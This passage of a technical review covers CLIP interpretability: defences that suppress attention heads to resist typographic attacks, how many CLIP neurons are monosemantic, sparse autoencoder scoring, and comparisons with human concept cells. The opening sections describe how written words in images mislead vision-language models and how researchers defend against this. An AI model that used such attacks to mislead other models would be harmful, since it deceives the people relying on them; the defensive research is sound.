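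For the defence, a single dictionary shared by all the heads ranked them by Text Attribution Score about as well as separate dictionaries did. A simple gradient measure with no dictionary also ranked them about as well. The Clarity Score, however, got much worse with a single dictionary. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained dictionary with random directions in each head's output and also reports better results than earlier defences.

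The Clarity Score works only if pictures that share nothing but a written word have dissimilar embeddings. CLIP can give such pictures similar embeddings because it responds to the word. When the team scored the heads on pictures that each contained one of only five words, CLIP placed pictures with the same word close together, and the score no longer identified the right heads. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, solved the problem.

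### Suppressing a head only when it is unusually active

The basic method suppresses the chosen heads for every picture, including those without any text. Liu and colleagues also tested a variant that decides separately for each picture. It measures the length $\varphi$ of the vector that a head adds to the class token, and suppresses the head only if

$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\varphi$ over pictures without text. If a head usually adds a vector of length 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and $\theta$ is 1, the method suppresses it only above 2.4 (these numbers are invented). The team tuned $\theta$ for each model and found values between 0.25 and 1.5, so a head often doesn't have to be very unusual to be suppressed.

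For the Clarity Score's heads, this reduced the average loss on clean pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points. The loss fell most for ViT-bigG/14, from 3.3 points to 0.4. But the defence weakened somewhat, with average accuracy on the Disentangling photographs falling from 82.4% to 76.8%.

This variant probably does little to preserve reading, because it suppresses the heads only when text is present, which is when a reading task requires them. Liu and colleagues did not measure how either version affects reading.

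### Models that use the patch tokens

Dyslexify protects only the class token. Systems such as LLaVA pass CLIP's patch tokens to a language model, and Hufe and colleagues note that those tokens can still contain information about the written word. Liu and colleagues therefore set the whole output of the reading heads to zero when they tested models that answer questions about pictures.

The gains were small. On the easiest set of attacked pictures, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.8% for Qwen3-VL 8B and from 49.9% to 52.3% for Gemma-3 12B, but hardly changed for InternVL3.5 8B (63.6% to 63.7%). In Gemma-3, switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads worked about as well, except on the hardest pictures. Information about the word may reach the language model in other ways, or these encoders may spread the processing of text across more heads.

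### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, suppressed features instead of attention heads, in the last layer of a ViT-B/32. They selected features that were more active when pictures had misleading text, added others with similar directions, and set them all to zero. This affected 495 of 49,152 features and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Accuracy on the Disentangling photographs rose from 54% to 79%, compared with 83% for Defense-Prefix and 88% for the two methods combined. On RTA-100 and the PAINT photographs, the gains were only 6 and 4 points.

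### Separate routes and shared neurons

CLIP's vision transformers evidently process information about writing partly separately from other visual information. A few attention heads in the late layers carry much of the information about writing to the class token, and a matrix applied to the final embedding can largely separate spelling from object identity. The separation is incomplete, because every model that Hufe and colleagues altered could still read some words.

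The defence's success doesn't show that later neurons keep words and objects apart, because it would succeed either way. If researchers cut the heads that carry the word "apple", a neuron that responds to both apples and the word will respond less to the word because less information about it arrives. The neuron's own weights are unchanged, and it would respond to the word as before if the information reached it by another route. Hufe and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and the behaviour of heads, but not how individual neurons respond to an object and its written name.

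Other evidence suggests that the routes for written words and pictures meet late in the network. Karki and colleagues found that a classifier trained on photographs of objects recognised the objects' written names well only in the last tenth of the network. Sparse dictionary features also vary in how far they separate writing from pictures. *From What to How* (2025) describes features of a CLIP ViT-L/14 that respond to printed captions or to the shape shared by the letter O and the digit 0, but also one for car logos, which often combine writing and pictures.

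The original multimodal neurons can't be tested by removing attention heads in this way, because they come before the only attention layer in CLIP's ResNets. Written words can activate the Spider-Man neuron only through convolutions, which combine writing and pictures from the first layer on.

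## How many CLIP neurons stand for a single concept

A neuron that responds to a company's logo, products and written name is monosemantic, because all three belong to one concept. A neuron that responds to ships and cars looks polysemantic, unless "vehicles" counts as one concept. Any count of single-concept neurons therefore depends on how broad a concept can be, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

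### A sample of 50 neurons

Goh and colleagues took 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and sorted them by hand. They judged 38 (76%) to be interpretable and 9 (18%) to be polysemantic, with facets that made sense individually. They could not yet explain the other 3 (6%).

With so few neurons, chance matters a good deal. The usual 95% interval for a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

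which gives 64% to 88% for the interpretable neurons, as Goh and colleagues report. The same formula gives about 7% to 29% for the polysemantic ones. In a layer of 2,560 neurons, that would mean anything from about 190 to 730 polysemantic neurons.

The interval doesn't account for disagreement about where a concept ends. For example, the Hitler neuron also responds to German food, so a strict judge might call it polysemantic. The 18% may also be too low if some neurons, like the snow neuron that Oikarinen and Weng studied, have a second meaning that appears only at weaker activations.

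Goh and colleagues also had the impression that single neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, which are random weighted sums of all the neurons in a layer. If CLIP spread every concept evenly over its neurons, the two would be equally easy to interpret.

### Conjoined neurons

Some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons combine concepts that are suspiciously linked. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and the word "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined". The concepts overlap superficially in one facet, here the spelling of their names, but the neuron also responds to other facets of each concept.

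These multimodal neurons differ from the Inception v1 unit that responds to cars and cats' heads, two concepts with no obvious connection. They also differ from a neuron that detects only the letters "Phil", which should not respond to a photograph of Philadelphia without any writing.

Goh and colleagues suggest three possible causes of this overlap. The neuron may be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet distinguish the words. The words may still be hard to distinguish in some images, such as those with very large type. Or the overlap may help the network represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting several concepts share each one, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis. Sharing does little harm if other neurons can resolve the ambiguity. For example, if a neuron for Asia is also active, "Philippines" becomes much more likely than "Philadelphia".

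The first two explanations fit Gjølbye and colleagues' finding that CLIP often places words with similar spellings close together. But the links could be coincidences, as Goh and colleagues acknowledge, because every concept has many facets that might overlap with another's. One could check this by measuring whether concepts that share a neuron have more similar names than randomly paired concepts.

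### Tracing a neuron's effect on the embedding

In their 2024 work on the vision transformer ViT-B/32, Gandelsman and colleagues judged neurons by their second-order effects, meaning what reaches the image embedding through the attention heads of later layers. At each token, a neuron adds a fixed vector $w$ multiplied by its activation there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, its second-order effect is

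$$\phi(I)=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\;p_i(I)\,a_{h,i}(I)\;\big(P\,V_h\,w\big)$$

where $p_i(I)$ is the neuron's activation at token $i$ of image $I$, and $a_{h,i}(I)$ is the attention that the class token gives to token $i$ in head $h$. The sum over $h$ covers all heads in later layers. $V_h$ is the head's matrix, and $P$ is the matrix that turns the class token into the embedding. Only the activation and the attention depend on the image.

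The researchers measured second-order effects because a neuron's direct contribution to the embedding is negligible and its overall effect is misleading. The overall effect is measured by replacing the neuron's activation with an average, but many neurons carry the same information and later layers compensate for the loss. Removing the overall effects of all the neurons in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 52.3%. Removing only their second-order effects, which later layers cannot compensate for, reduced it to 29.6%.

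Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, but this doesn't show that each neuron stands for a single concept. In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, 2% is 1,000 photographs, as many as in 20 of its categories. A neuron could be this selective and still respond to two unrelated concepts, such as yachts and convertibles.

A neuron's effect has roughly the same direction for every image. That direction accounts for only 48.2% of the variation in the effects in layer 9, but replacing each effect with its part along the direction hardly changed ImageNet accuracy. The direction can be described with words because it lies in the space that CLIP's images and captions share. A weighted sum of at most 128 text embeddings approximates it, with the texts chosen from a large pool such as the 30,000 most common English words.

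The four words with the largest weights for neuron 2914 were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". The top four texts from a pool of image descriptions mentioned a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a celebrity endorsing a brand and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The images on which the neuron had the largest effects showed both cars and boats. Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that such neurons are polysemantic.

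Other examples look more coherent. The top words for neuron 4 were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which all suit winter. Even neuron 2914 may have a theme, since limousines, yachts, convertibles, celebrities and pinstriped suits all suggest wealth, though the bullmastiff and the cirrus clouds don't fit. Word lists are also weak evidence by themselves, because the top four texts give only part of the direction, and a sum of up to 128 texts can include some that only correct small errors in the approximation.

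Another experiment gives better evidence that unrelated concepts share neurons. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, the team found the 100 neurons that most affected the choice between those two labels and collected other words connected with those neurons. A language model wrote scenes that combined a dog with these other things, and an image generator drew them. On average, 22.7 out of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of labels, the rate was between 5.3 and 8.0 per 100, compared with at most 1.3 for random neurons. The overlaps therefore affect CLIP's answers, but the experiment tested groups of neurons and does not show what share of neurons are polysemantic.

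### Why top images can give a different answer

A neuron doesn't always have its largest effect on the images that activate it most, because the effect also depends on attention. In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 10 on one patch of a yacht photograph, but a later head gives that patch only 0.01 of its attention, so the product is 0.1. On a photograph of a convertible, the activation is 3 and the attention is 0.2, so the product is 0.6. The neuron looks like a boat detector if the images are ranked by activation, even though it has a larger effect on the convertible.

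Tracing can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Bu and Gandelsman traced the routes from neurons through attention heads in the ResNet RN50x16. Neuron 2384 in this model has its largest effects on pictures of routers. When they combined all its routes into one direction and described that direction with words, the top results were "kobe", "alfa" (with a negative weight) and "redmond", but the route through head 35 alone gave "routers".

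### A score for single-concept units

Hand-sorting and word lists both rely on someone's judgement of what belongs together. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed an automatic measure, the MonoSemanticity score. It is high if the images that activate a unit look alike to a separate image encoder, which acts as the judge. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity between the judge's embeddings of images $n$ and $m$, and $\tilde a_n$ the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest value over all the images is 0 and its highest is 1. The score is

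$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

This is the average similarity over all pairs of images, in which a pair counts more if both images activate the unit strongly.

In an example with invented numbers, a Spider-Man unit has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of the hero and 0.5 on an image of the word "spider". Its activation is 0 on every other image, so only these three count.

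| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both photographs | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| First photograph and word | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Second photograph and word | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The weights add up to 1.7 and the products to 0.65, so the score is $0.65/1.7\approx0.38$. If the unit did not respond to the word at all, only the first pair would count and the score would be 0.70.

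To check the score against human judgement, the team showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each of 1,000 such questions, and their majority answer agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

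### CLIP's own units and sparse autoencoder features

Pach and colleagues then compared the units of a CLIP ViT-L/14 with the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer. The table gives results for the final embedding and one type of autoencoder, called Matryoshka because it learns its features in nested groups. They scored both using either DINOv2, which was trained without captions, or a smaller CLIP model.

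| Units | Average (DINOv2) | Highest (DINOv2) | Average (CLIP) | Highest (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder, same number of features | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder, 4 times as many | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Autoencoder, 64 times as many | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

When scored with DINOv2, about 90% of the features in the smallest autoencoder scored higher than CLIP's own units, so having more features does not fully explain the improvement. The perfect scores in the largest autoencoder may mean less than they seem to, since a feature active for only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

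However, the "neurons" in the first row are individual numbers in the class token or the final embedding, not the MLP neurons that Gandelsman and colleagues studied. A network can represent a concept with any combination of these numbers, so there is less reason to expect a single number to have a meaning of its own.

The score is also a poor test of such units. Their values can be positive or negative, so an ordinary image lands at about 0.5 after rescaling and still counts toward the score. A collection of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs, with a typical weight of about 0.25. The 100 most activating images form only 4,950 pairs, so they have almost no influence on the score even though their weights are near 1. The score is therefore close to the average similarity of any two images, whatever the unit responds to.

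The published figures fit this explanation. With DINOv2 as judge, Pach and colleagues report an average score of 0.0135 for CLIP's own units in the final embedding, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. Hundreds of units are unlikely to be equally polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder feature, by contrast, is exactly zero for most images, so its score reflects the images that activate it. The comparison between 0.01 and 0.82 thus exaggerates how much the units differ in coherence. A neuron in a CLIP ResNet would be easier to score fairly, because the ReLU sets its negative values to zero, but the team tested only vision transformers.

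Human ratings, which don't rely on the score, also support the direction of the result. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people examined units from CLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary vision transformer. They found sparse autoencoder features consistently easier to interpret than raw neurons.

### The choice of judge

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, July 2026) showed that the score depends strongly on the judge, the model used to measure how similar images are. On a set of natural photographs, the average similarity between two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP-2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. The same units scored highest with CLIP as judge and lowest with DINOv3. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, and no fixed value, such as 0.5, can serve as the threshold for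 a single concept.

Their alternative, which needs no judge, represents each image by the set of sparse autoencoder features it activates. For two images that activate the same feature, it divides the number of features that both activate by the number that at least one activates. The feature's score is the average of this ratio over many such pairs. A feature for birds' wings should score well, because images with wings often also activate features for beaks and feathers.

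For autoencoders trained on DINOv3, features ranked similarly under the two scores, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. The scores agreed less consistently for CLIP, whose high average similarity affects the older score more than the new one. CLIP's features still ranked first under the new score in 13 of the 18 configurations, and BLIP-2's in the other five, but the gaps between models were smaller.

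*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports a MonoSemanticity score of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text in one layer of a vision-language model, and suggests that single visual concepts are harder to learn. The gap could also arise if the judge gives texts higher similarity scores than images in general.

### Whether the score penalises multimodal neurons

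In the Spider-Man example, the neuron's response to the written word lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.38. A photograph of a teapot with the same activation and the same similarity to the other two images would have lowered it just as much. The score measures only how similar the images are, so it can't distinguish a second facet of one concept from an unrelated concept.

Scores based on DINOv2 embeddings probably underrate multimodal units in particular. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a CLIP feature for accidents that responds strongly to both news photographs of car crashes and stylised drawings of collisions. DINOv2 had no single feature for both, only separate features for lower-level visual patterns such as crumpled metal. If its embeddings also place the photographs and drawings far apart, the CLIP feature would get a lower score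 because it is abstract.

Using CLIP to measure how similar the images are might reduce the problem but would not remove it, because CLIP's image embeddings also depend heavily on the kind of image. It would also make the test partly circular, because if CLIP confuses the Philippines with Philadelphia, its similarity scores for a conjoined neuron's images may be too high. Filus and Pokuciński's score has a similar weakness, because a photograph of Spider-Man and the word "spider" on a white background may share only one or two active features.

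Pach and colleagues' human study can't settle the matter either. They asked people which images looked more similar, so a set that mixed faces with written names would have been at a disadvantage. The images came from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs and has few drawings or rendered words, so a multimodal unit would often go undetected instead of getting a lower score.

One way around this is to score each kind of input separately. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) does this for images and typed captions, using MetaCLIP, a version of CLIP, to compute the scores. It finds that features are more coherent when an autoencoder keeps separate directions for images and captions. Scoring facets this way would give the Spider-Man unit 0.70 for its photographs, without comparing them with the word. But a unit that responded to Spider-Man photographs and the word "teapot" would score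 just as well, so someone would still have to check that the facets belong together.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes parts of CLIP with lists of concepts instead of comparing images, and has a language model rate each list from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (one clear meaning). The instructions allow an abstract theme, so "spider", "comic" and "superhero" could get a high rating. But a judge might be too generous and also give a high rating to "yacht", "cabriolet" and "motorhome" because they all relate to travel. The method also can't show whether a unit responds to photographs, written words or both.

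### How many neurons are multimodal at all

A neuron can stand for a single concept without being multimodal. A neuron that responds only to photographs of dogs would count as interpretable in the sample of 50, so the 76% is not an estimate of the share of multimodal neurons.

Other counts don't establish how many neurons stand for a single concept either. The older system MILAN gave the label "text" to about a third of the neurons that Hoang and colleagues studied, but that label doesn't show whether those neurons also respond to the things the words name. Goh and colleagues' estimate of about 4% covers only region neurons.

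*Color in Visual-Language Models* tested multimodality more systematically by using a subject that is easy to control. The researchers made 495,000 images of colour words, with every combination of 11 words, 10 ink colours and 9 background colours in which all three differed. For each neuron $n$ in a CLIP ResNet, they took the $N$ images that activated it most and calculated

$$f_c(n)=\frac{\sum_{j\in c}w_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j}$$

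where $w_j$ is the activation on image $j$, and the upper sum includes only images with a particular property $c$, such as the written word "red" or red ink. If every activation were equal and 60 of the top 100 images contained the word "red", the index for that word would be 0.6.

The team divided the neurons into five types:

- Colour neurons respond to a colour in the ink or the background.
- Any-word neurons respond to writing, whatever it says.
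- Colour-word neurons respond to one colour's written name, whatever the ink.
- Colour-multimodal neurons respond to the same colour as a word, as ink and as a background.
- The remaining neurons respond only weakly to these images, with a maximum activation less than half of their maximum on ImageNet.

Colour-word neurons became more common in deeper layers. Multimodal colour neurons were less common than neurons for text and, surprisingly, appeared in the shallower layers. The researchers suggest this is because colour is a simple visual property. However, Goh and colleagues' yellow neuron is in the last layer, so multimodal colour neurons are not confined to shallower layers.

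The early neurons may not represent the meaning of colour words. A neuron that responds to red patches and happens to respond to some letter shape in "red" would meet the definition. If neurons' preferred words were unrelated to their preferred colours, the two would still match about one time in 11, so there would have to be more matches than that to show that these neurons connect words with colours. Related words would be a better test, because if a neuron responds to "banana" as well as "yellow", its response can't depend only on the letters of one colour name.

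Later work on larger vision-language models uses "multimodal" in a different sense. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) classifies neurons as visual, text or multimodal by whether they respond to parts of the image, to typed words or to both. A neuron that responds to photographs and to writing inside them, but not to typed words, would count as visual under this classification.

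### ResNets and vision transformers

Most of the evidence for multimodal neurons comes from ResNets. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues created feature visualizations for many vision transformers and compared them with the ImageNet pictures that most activated the same neurons. In models trained only on images, neurons responded to physical objects and shapes. CLIP's vision transformers also had neurons for abstract subjects, including one for death and one for music that responded to a wide range of scenes. Others responded to visual counterparts of prepositions and adjectives.

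This suggests that training with captions makes the neurons of vision transformers more abstract too. But Ghiasi and colleagues chose their examples and did not measure how common such neurons are. The images they show for the death neuron come from ImageNet, so they do not establish that the neuron responds to the written word "death", which it would have to do to be multimodal in the 2021 sense.

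The visualizations were clear for neurons in the middle layer of an MLP but mostly uninterpretable for the attention layers' internal values. In ViT-B/16, the model Ghiasi and colleagues mainly studied, the MLP's middle layer has 3,072 numbers per patch and the attention layers have 768. They suspect that the wider layer has enough room to represent concepts separately, while the narrower one has to mix them. This may also help explain why single numbers in CLIP's class token, which is as narrow as the attention layers, are harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features.

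ResNets and vision transformers also seem to differ in how a neuron affects the embedding. In ViT-B/32, one direction per neuron preserved nearly all of the accuracy. In RN50x16, Bu and Gandelsman found that using one direction per neuron lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%. With two directions it was 69.0%, and with four it was 70.0%. When they treated each pair of a neuron and an attention head separately, one direction per pair kept the full 70.7%.

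A ResNet neuron can affect the embedding differently through different attention heads. For example, neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through head 21 is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. This suggests that a neuron whose effect has several directions is not necessarily polysemantic, since the directions may correspond to narrower parts of one concept. Some neuron-head pairs still mix unrelated things, so dividing neurons by head does not remove all polysemanticity.

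The two accuracy results are not directly comparable. Bu and Gandelsman simplified the whole final step from neurons to embedding, while Gandelsman and colleagues simplified one route from one layer at a time and left the rest of the transformer's output unchanged. A small error in each neuron would lower accuracy more in Bu and Gandelsman's test.

It is also unclear whether ResNet neurons are more often monosemantic than transformer neurons. The hand-sorted sample suggests that about three-quarters of the ResNet neurons in the last layer are interpretable. The transformer results include many mixed neurons but no equivalent percentage. The ResNet neurons also sit just before the final attention layer, while the transformer neurons come from several layers further back. For a fair comparison, the same people would have to sort random neurons from both designs, at similar distances from the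 output, using photographs, drawings and rendered words.

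## Comparison with concept cells in the human brain

Concept cells, which inspired the name "multimodal neurons", are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to a particular person or thing across different pictures and to its name. This region, deep in each side of the brain, includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, and people need it to form new memories of events. Concept cells and CLIP's neurons both respond to a face and the matching written name, but their responses differ in other ways, and researchers have tested them using very different methods.

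### Recording single neurons in patients

Brain scans can't pick out single neurons, and implanting electrodes in healthy people just for research would be unethical, so researchers record from neurons in epilepsy patients. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) explains that drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can help some of them by removing the tissue where the seizures start. If other tests don't locate that tissue, surgeons implant electrodes and wait for seizures, which takes a few days to a couple of weeks. Wires 40 micrometres wide protrude from the tip of each electrode and pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby neurons.

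One wire usually picks up spikes from several neurons, so software sorts the spikes by their shape. In one 16-minute recording, a wire in the hippocampus picked up 17,439 spikes. A neuron that responded to Vladimir Putin produced 4% of them, and one that responded to the Taj Mahal produced 1%. The response to the Taj Mahal became visible only after the software separated that neuron's spikes from the others. Researchers call each sorted signal a unit. A single unit is probably one neuron, while a multi-unit combines several neurons that the software couldn't separate.

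Concept cells respond to so few things that researchers first have to find pictures that activate them. In a screening session of about half an hour, they show the patient around 100 pictures, six times each. The pictures show celebrities, landmarks, animals, and the patient's own family and friends, because these neurons respond more often to things that matter to the patient. The researchers analyse the recordings within hours and return with more pictures of whatever caused a response.

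### The Jennifer Aniston cell

In 2005, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues reported on eight patients in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. For each picture that had caused a response in screening, the researchers prepared three to eight different pictures of the same subject for the testing session. They counted a response only if a unit fired at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared and its firing exceeded the baseline average by more than five standard deviations. Of 993 units (343 single units and 650 multi-units), 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, these units responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

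The team then tested whether a unit responded to a subject in general or only to particular pictures. They scored each unit by the probability that a random picture of the subject produces more spikes than a random picture of something else, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For 51 units, the score for a real subject was higher than the scores for all 99 random groups of pictures. The median score of these units was 0.94. Most of them (38) responded to people, and the rest to landmarks, animals or food.

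The best-known unit responded to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston by herself, with a score of 1.00. It fired about five spikes soon after each one appeared and was otherwise almost silent. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, so her presence in a picture was not enough to make it fire. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. It also responded to her dressed as Catwoman, but not to Catwoman pictures that didn't show her. The Halle Berry unit responded to the actress whatever she wore, unlike CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, which responds to the character, including people in the costume.

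A third unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera", and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. Its response seems to have depended on what the patient believed the building was.

### Written and spoken names

The patient saw the written names on a screen and had to recognize the words visually, as CLIP's image encoder does with rendered text. In 2009, the same group added names spoken by a computer. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, a 2013 article, quotes two of the results. One neuron responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. Another responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name.

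In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) showed each picture 30 times, because six presentations were too few to compare a neuron's responses to different pictures of one person. They recorded 450 units in six patients and tested each subject (a person or thing) with three pictures, the written name and the spoken name. Thirty-five units responded, some to more than one subject, which gave 47 pairs of a unit and a subject. In 77% of these pairs, the unit tended to respond to all three pictures. It responded to the written name in 38% and to the spoken name in 45%, and it met all three criteria in 28%.

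*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent count. Of 1,415 units recorded in 17 patients, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the written name of what the picture showed.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share that responded to the written name |
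|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues, 2005 | Units that responded to any picture | 6% (8 of 132) |
| Rey and colleagues, 2020 | Combinations of a unit and a subject | 38% |
| Niediek and colleagues, 2026 | Units that responded to exactly one picture | 27% (86 of 314) |

These percentages don't show that concept cells became more common. The 2005 study tested names in only 18 of its 21 sessions, and its share includes units that had not shown a consistent response to any one subject. The 2020 study had five times as many presentations, which makes weaker responses easier to detect. All three show that many selective neurons in this region don't respond to the written name.

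The share of selective units that respond to the name also varies by brain region. In Niediek and colleagues' data, it was 43% in the amygdala and 32% in the hippocampus, but only 12% in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area. A neuron can be highly selective for a picture without being a concept cell, just as a CLIP neuron can represent a single concept without being multimodal.

### Why researchers reject the "grandmother cell"

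A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that represents one person, such as your grandmother, and nothing else. In the extreme version, you would recognise her only when that cell fired. In the original paper, Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons against calling the Aniston cell a grandmother cell, though it seems to fit the description. Some units responded to more than one person or object. The researchers could show only a tiny fraction of the things a patient knows. They also found pictures that made units respond within half an hour, which would be very unlikely if each cell responded to only one subject.

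A rough calculation illustrates the last argument. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people and things, each neuron responds to just one of them, and the researchers choose their pictures at random. With the study's averages of 47 units and 94 screening pictures, they should find about $47\times94/10{,}000\approx0.4$ responsive units per session. They found about six. The researchers chose familiar subjects, which raises the expected number, but the gap still suggests that a typical cell responds to several things.

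The 2005 data support the first argument less strongly than they appear to. Eight of the 51 consistent units responded to two subjects, but six of these eight were multi-units, which could have combined two neurons that each responded to one subject. The 2020 study gives better evidence. Seven of its 35 responsive units responded to more than one subject, and only four of the 35 were multi-units, so at least three of the seven were probably single neurons.

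The extreme version also fails because far too many cells respond to each person. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that a familiar concept activates about 0.2% of the neurons in the medial temporal lobe. In a population of a billion neurons, that would be two million cells, so losing one should hardly matter.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that grandmother cells are widely used in the brain, citing as evidence cells that respond to a concept in pictures, text and sound. If a grandmother cell only has to carry a meaning that researchers can read from that cell alone, some concept cells may qualify, and the Trump neuron in CLIP would qualify under a similar definition. Neither would qualify if the cell had to respond only to that concept.

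### One Trump neuron and many Trump cells

CLIP's Donald Trump neuron responds strongly to Trump and more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence. According to Rey and colleagues, a concept cell that responds to one person has about a 4% chance of also responding to a particular close associate, compared with below 1% for an unrelated person. When a concept cell does respond to both people, it tends to respond to them equally strongly, unlike the Trump neuron.

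Suppose a photograph of Trump activates 1,000 cells in someone's medial temporal lobe. The estimates below use the 2020 study's approximate figures, which are for people other than Trump.

| What the person sees next | How many of the 1,000 cells fire again |
|---|---|
| Another photograph of Trump | About 800 |
| His written name | About 400 |
| A photograph of Mike Pence | About 40 |
| A photograph of an unrelated footballer | Fewer than 10 |

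The brain could therefore distinguish Trump from Pence by which cells are active, even though activity in the 40 shared cells doesn't distinguish them. In CLIP, how strongly the Trump neuron activates helps distinguish the two men, as does the activity of other neurons.

Comparisons of firing strength suggest that concept cells respond in an almost all-or-none way. In the 2020 study, most pictures that activated a cell did so at close to its maximum, and most others left it at its baseline. When the researchers used the number of spikes to guess which of the activating pictures a patient was looking at, they did better than chance for only 7 of the 35 units. Response strength differed significantly in 35% of pairs of a picture and a written name, compared with 20% of pairs of pictures.

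A concept cell may respond differently to two pictures even when recordings of its firing don't show a difference, because firing varies from one presentation to the next and this variation can hide small differences. CLIP always produces the same activations for the same image, so any difference between its activations for two images can be measured exactly.

*Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2025) challenges the all-or-none account. The researchers analysed spikes while the patient was still looking at pictures, then chose new pictures close in meaning to those that had already activated the cell. Concept cells showed graded responses, which weakened as the pictures became less similar in meaning. This decline was steepest in the hippocampus.

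The two findings may be compatible. Rey and colleagues mainly compared pictures of the same person, and each follow-up session covered only a few subjects. A cell could respond equally to every picture of Trump and still respond more weakly to subjects less closely related to him. If so, concept cells would be more like the Trump neuron than the 2020 results suggest. However, Rey and colleagues point to earlier work in which they checked that their method of choosing pictures didn't miss responses of intermediate strength.

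The Trump neuron's negative values have no obvious counterpart in these recordings. A brain cell can't fire fewer than zero spikes, and the Aniston cell averaged only 0.02 spikes in the 0.7 seconds before a picture, so its firing could hardly decrease. The wires record only spikes from nearby cells, not the inhibition that may keep a cell silent. Rey and colleagues also counted any firing below baseline as zero when they measured response strength. Goh and colleagues found CLIP's negative values by looking before the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If they had looked only after it, the Trump neuron would have shown no response to rainbow flags, like a silent brain cell.

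### What a hundred pictures can miss

Goh and colleagues could search millions of images for the ones that activated a neuron most, moderately or least. A patient in a concept cell study sees about 100 pictures in a session. This difference alone could make a concept cell look more selective than a CLIP neuron.

CLIP's *Friends* neuron responds to Jennifer Aniston. If researchers had tested it on 100 pictures of celebrities and landmarks that included Aniston but nobody else from the series, it would have looked like an Aniston neuron. A neuron in a patient's brain could be misidentified in the same way, and to discover the mistake, researchers would have to think of the right extra picture before the recording ended.

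Selection also affects estimates of how common each kind of response is. Researchers run follow-up tests with pictures that have already activated a unit, so their percentages describe responsive units and not the whole region. In the 2020 study, one of the three pictures of each subject had already activated the unit in screening, which could have made the units look more consistent. When Rey and colleagues excluded that picture, a unit that responded to one of the two new pictures had a 75% chance of responding to the other, close to the 78% they found with all three pictures.

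The subjects also differ because a patient's concept cells reflect one person's life, while CLIP's categories come from captions written by millions of people. Rey and colleagues, for example, recorded a multi-unit that responded to pictures of the patient and his daughter. CLIP would have a neuron for a private family only if its training data contained many pictures of them.

### Learning, memory and attention

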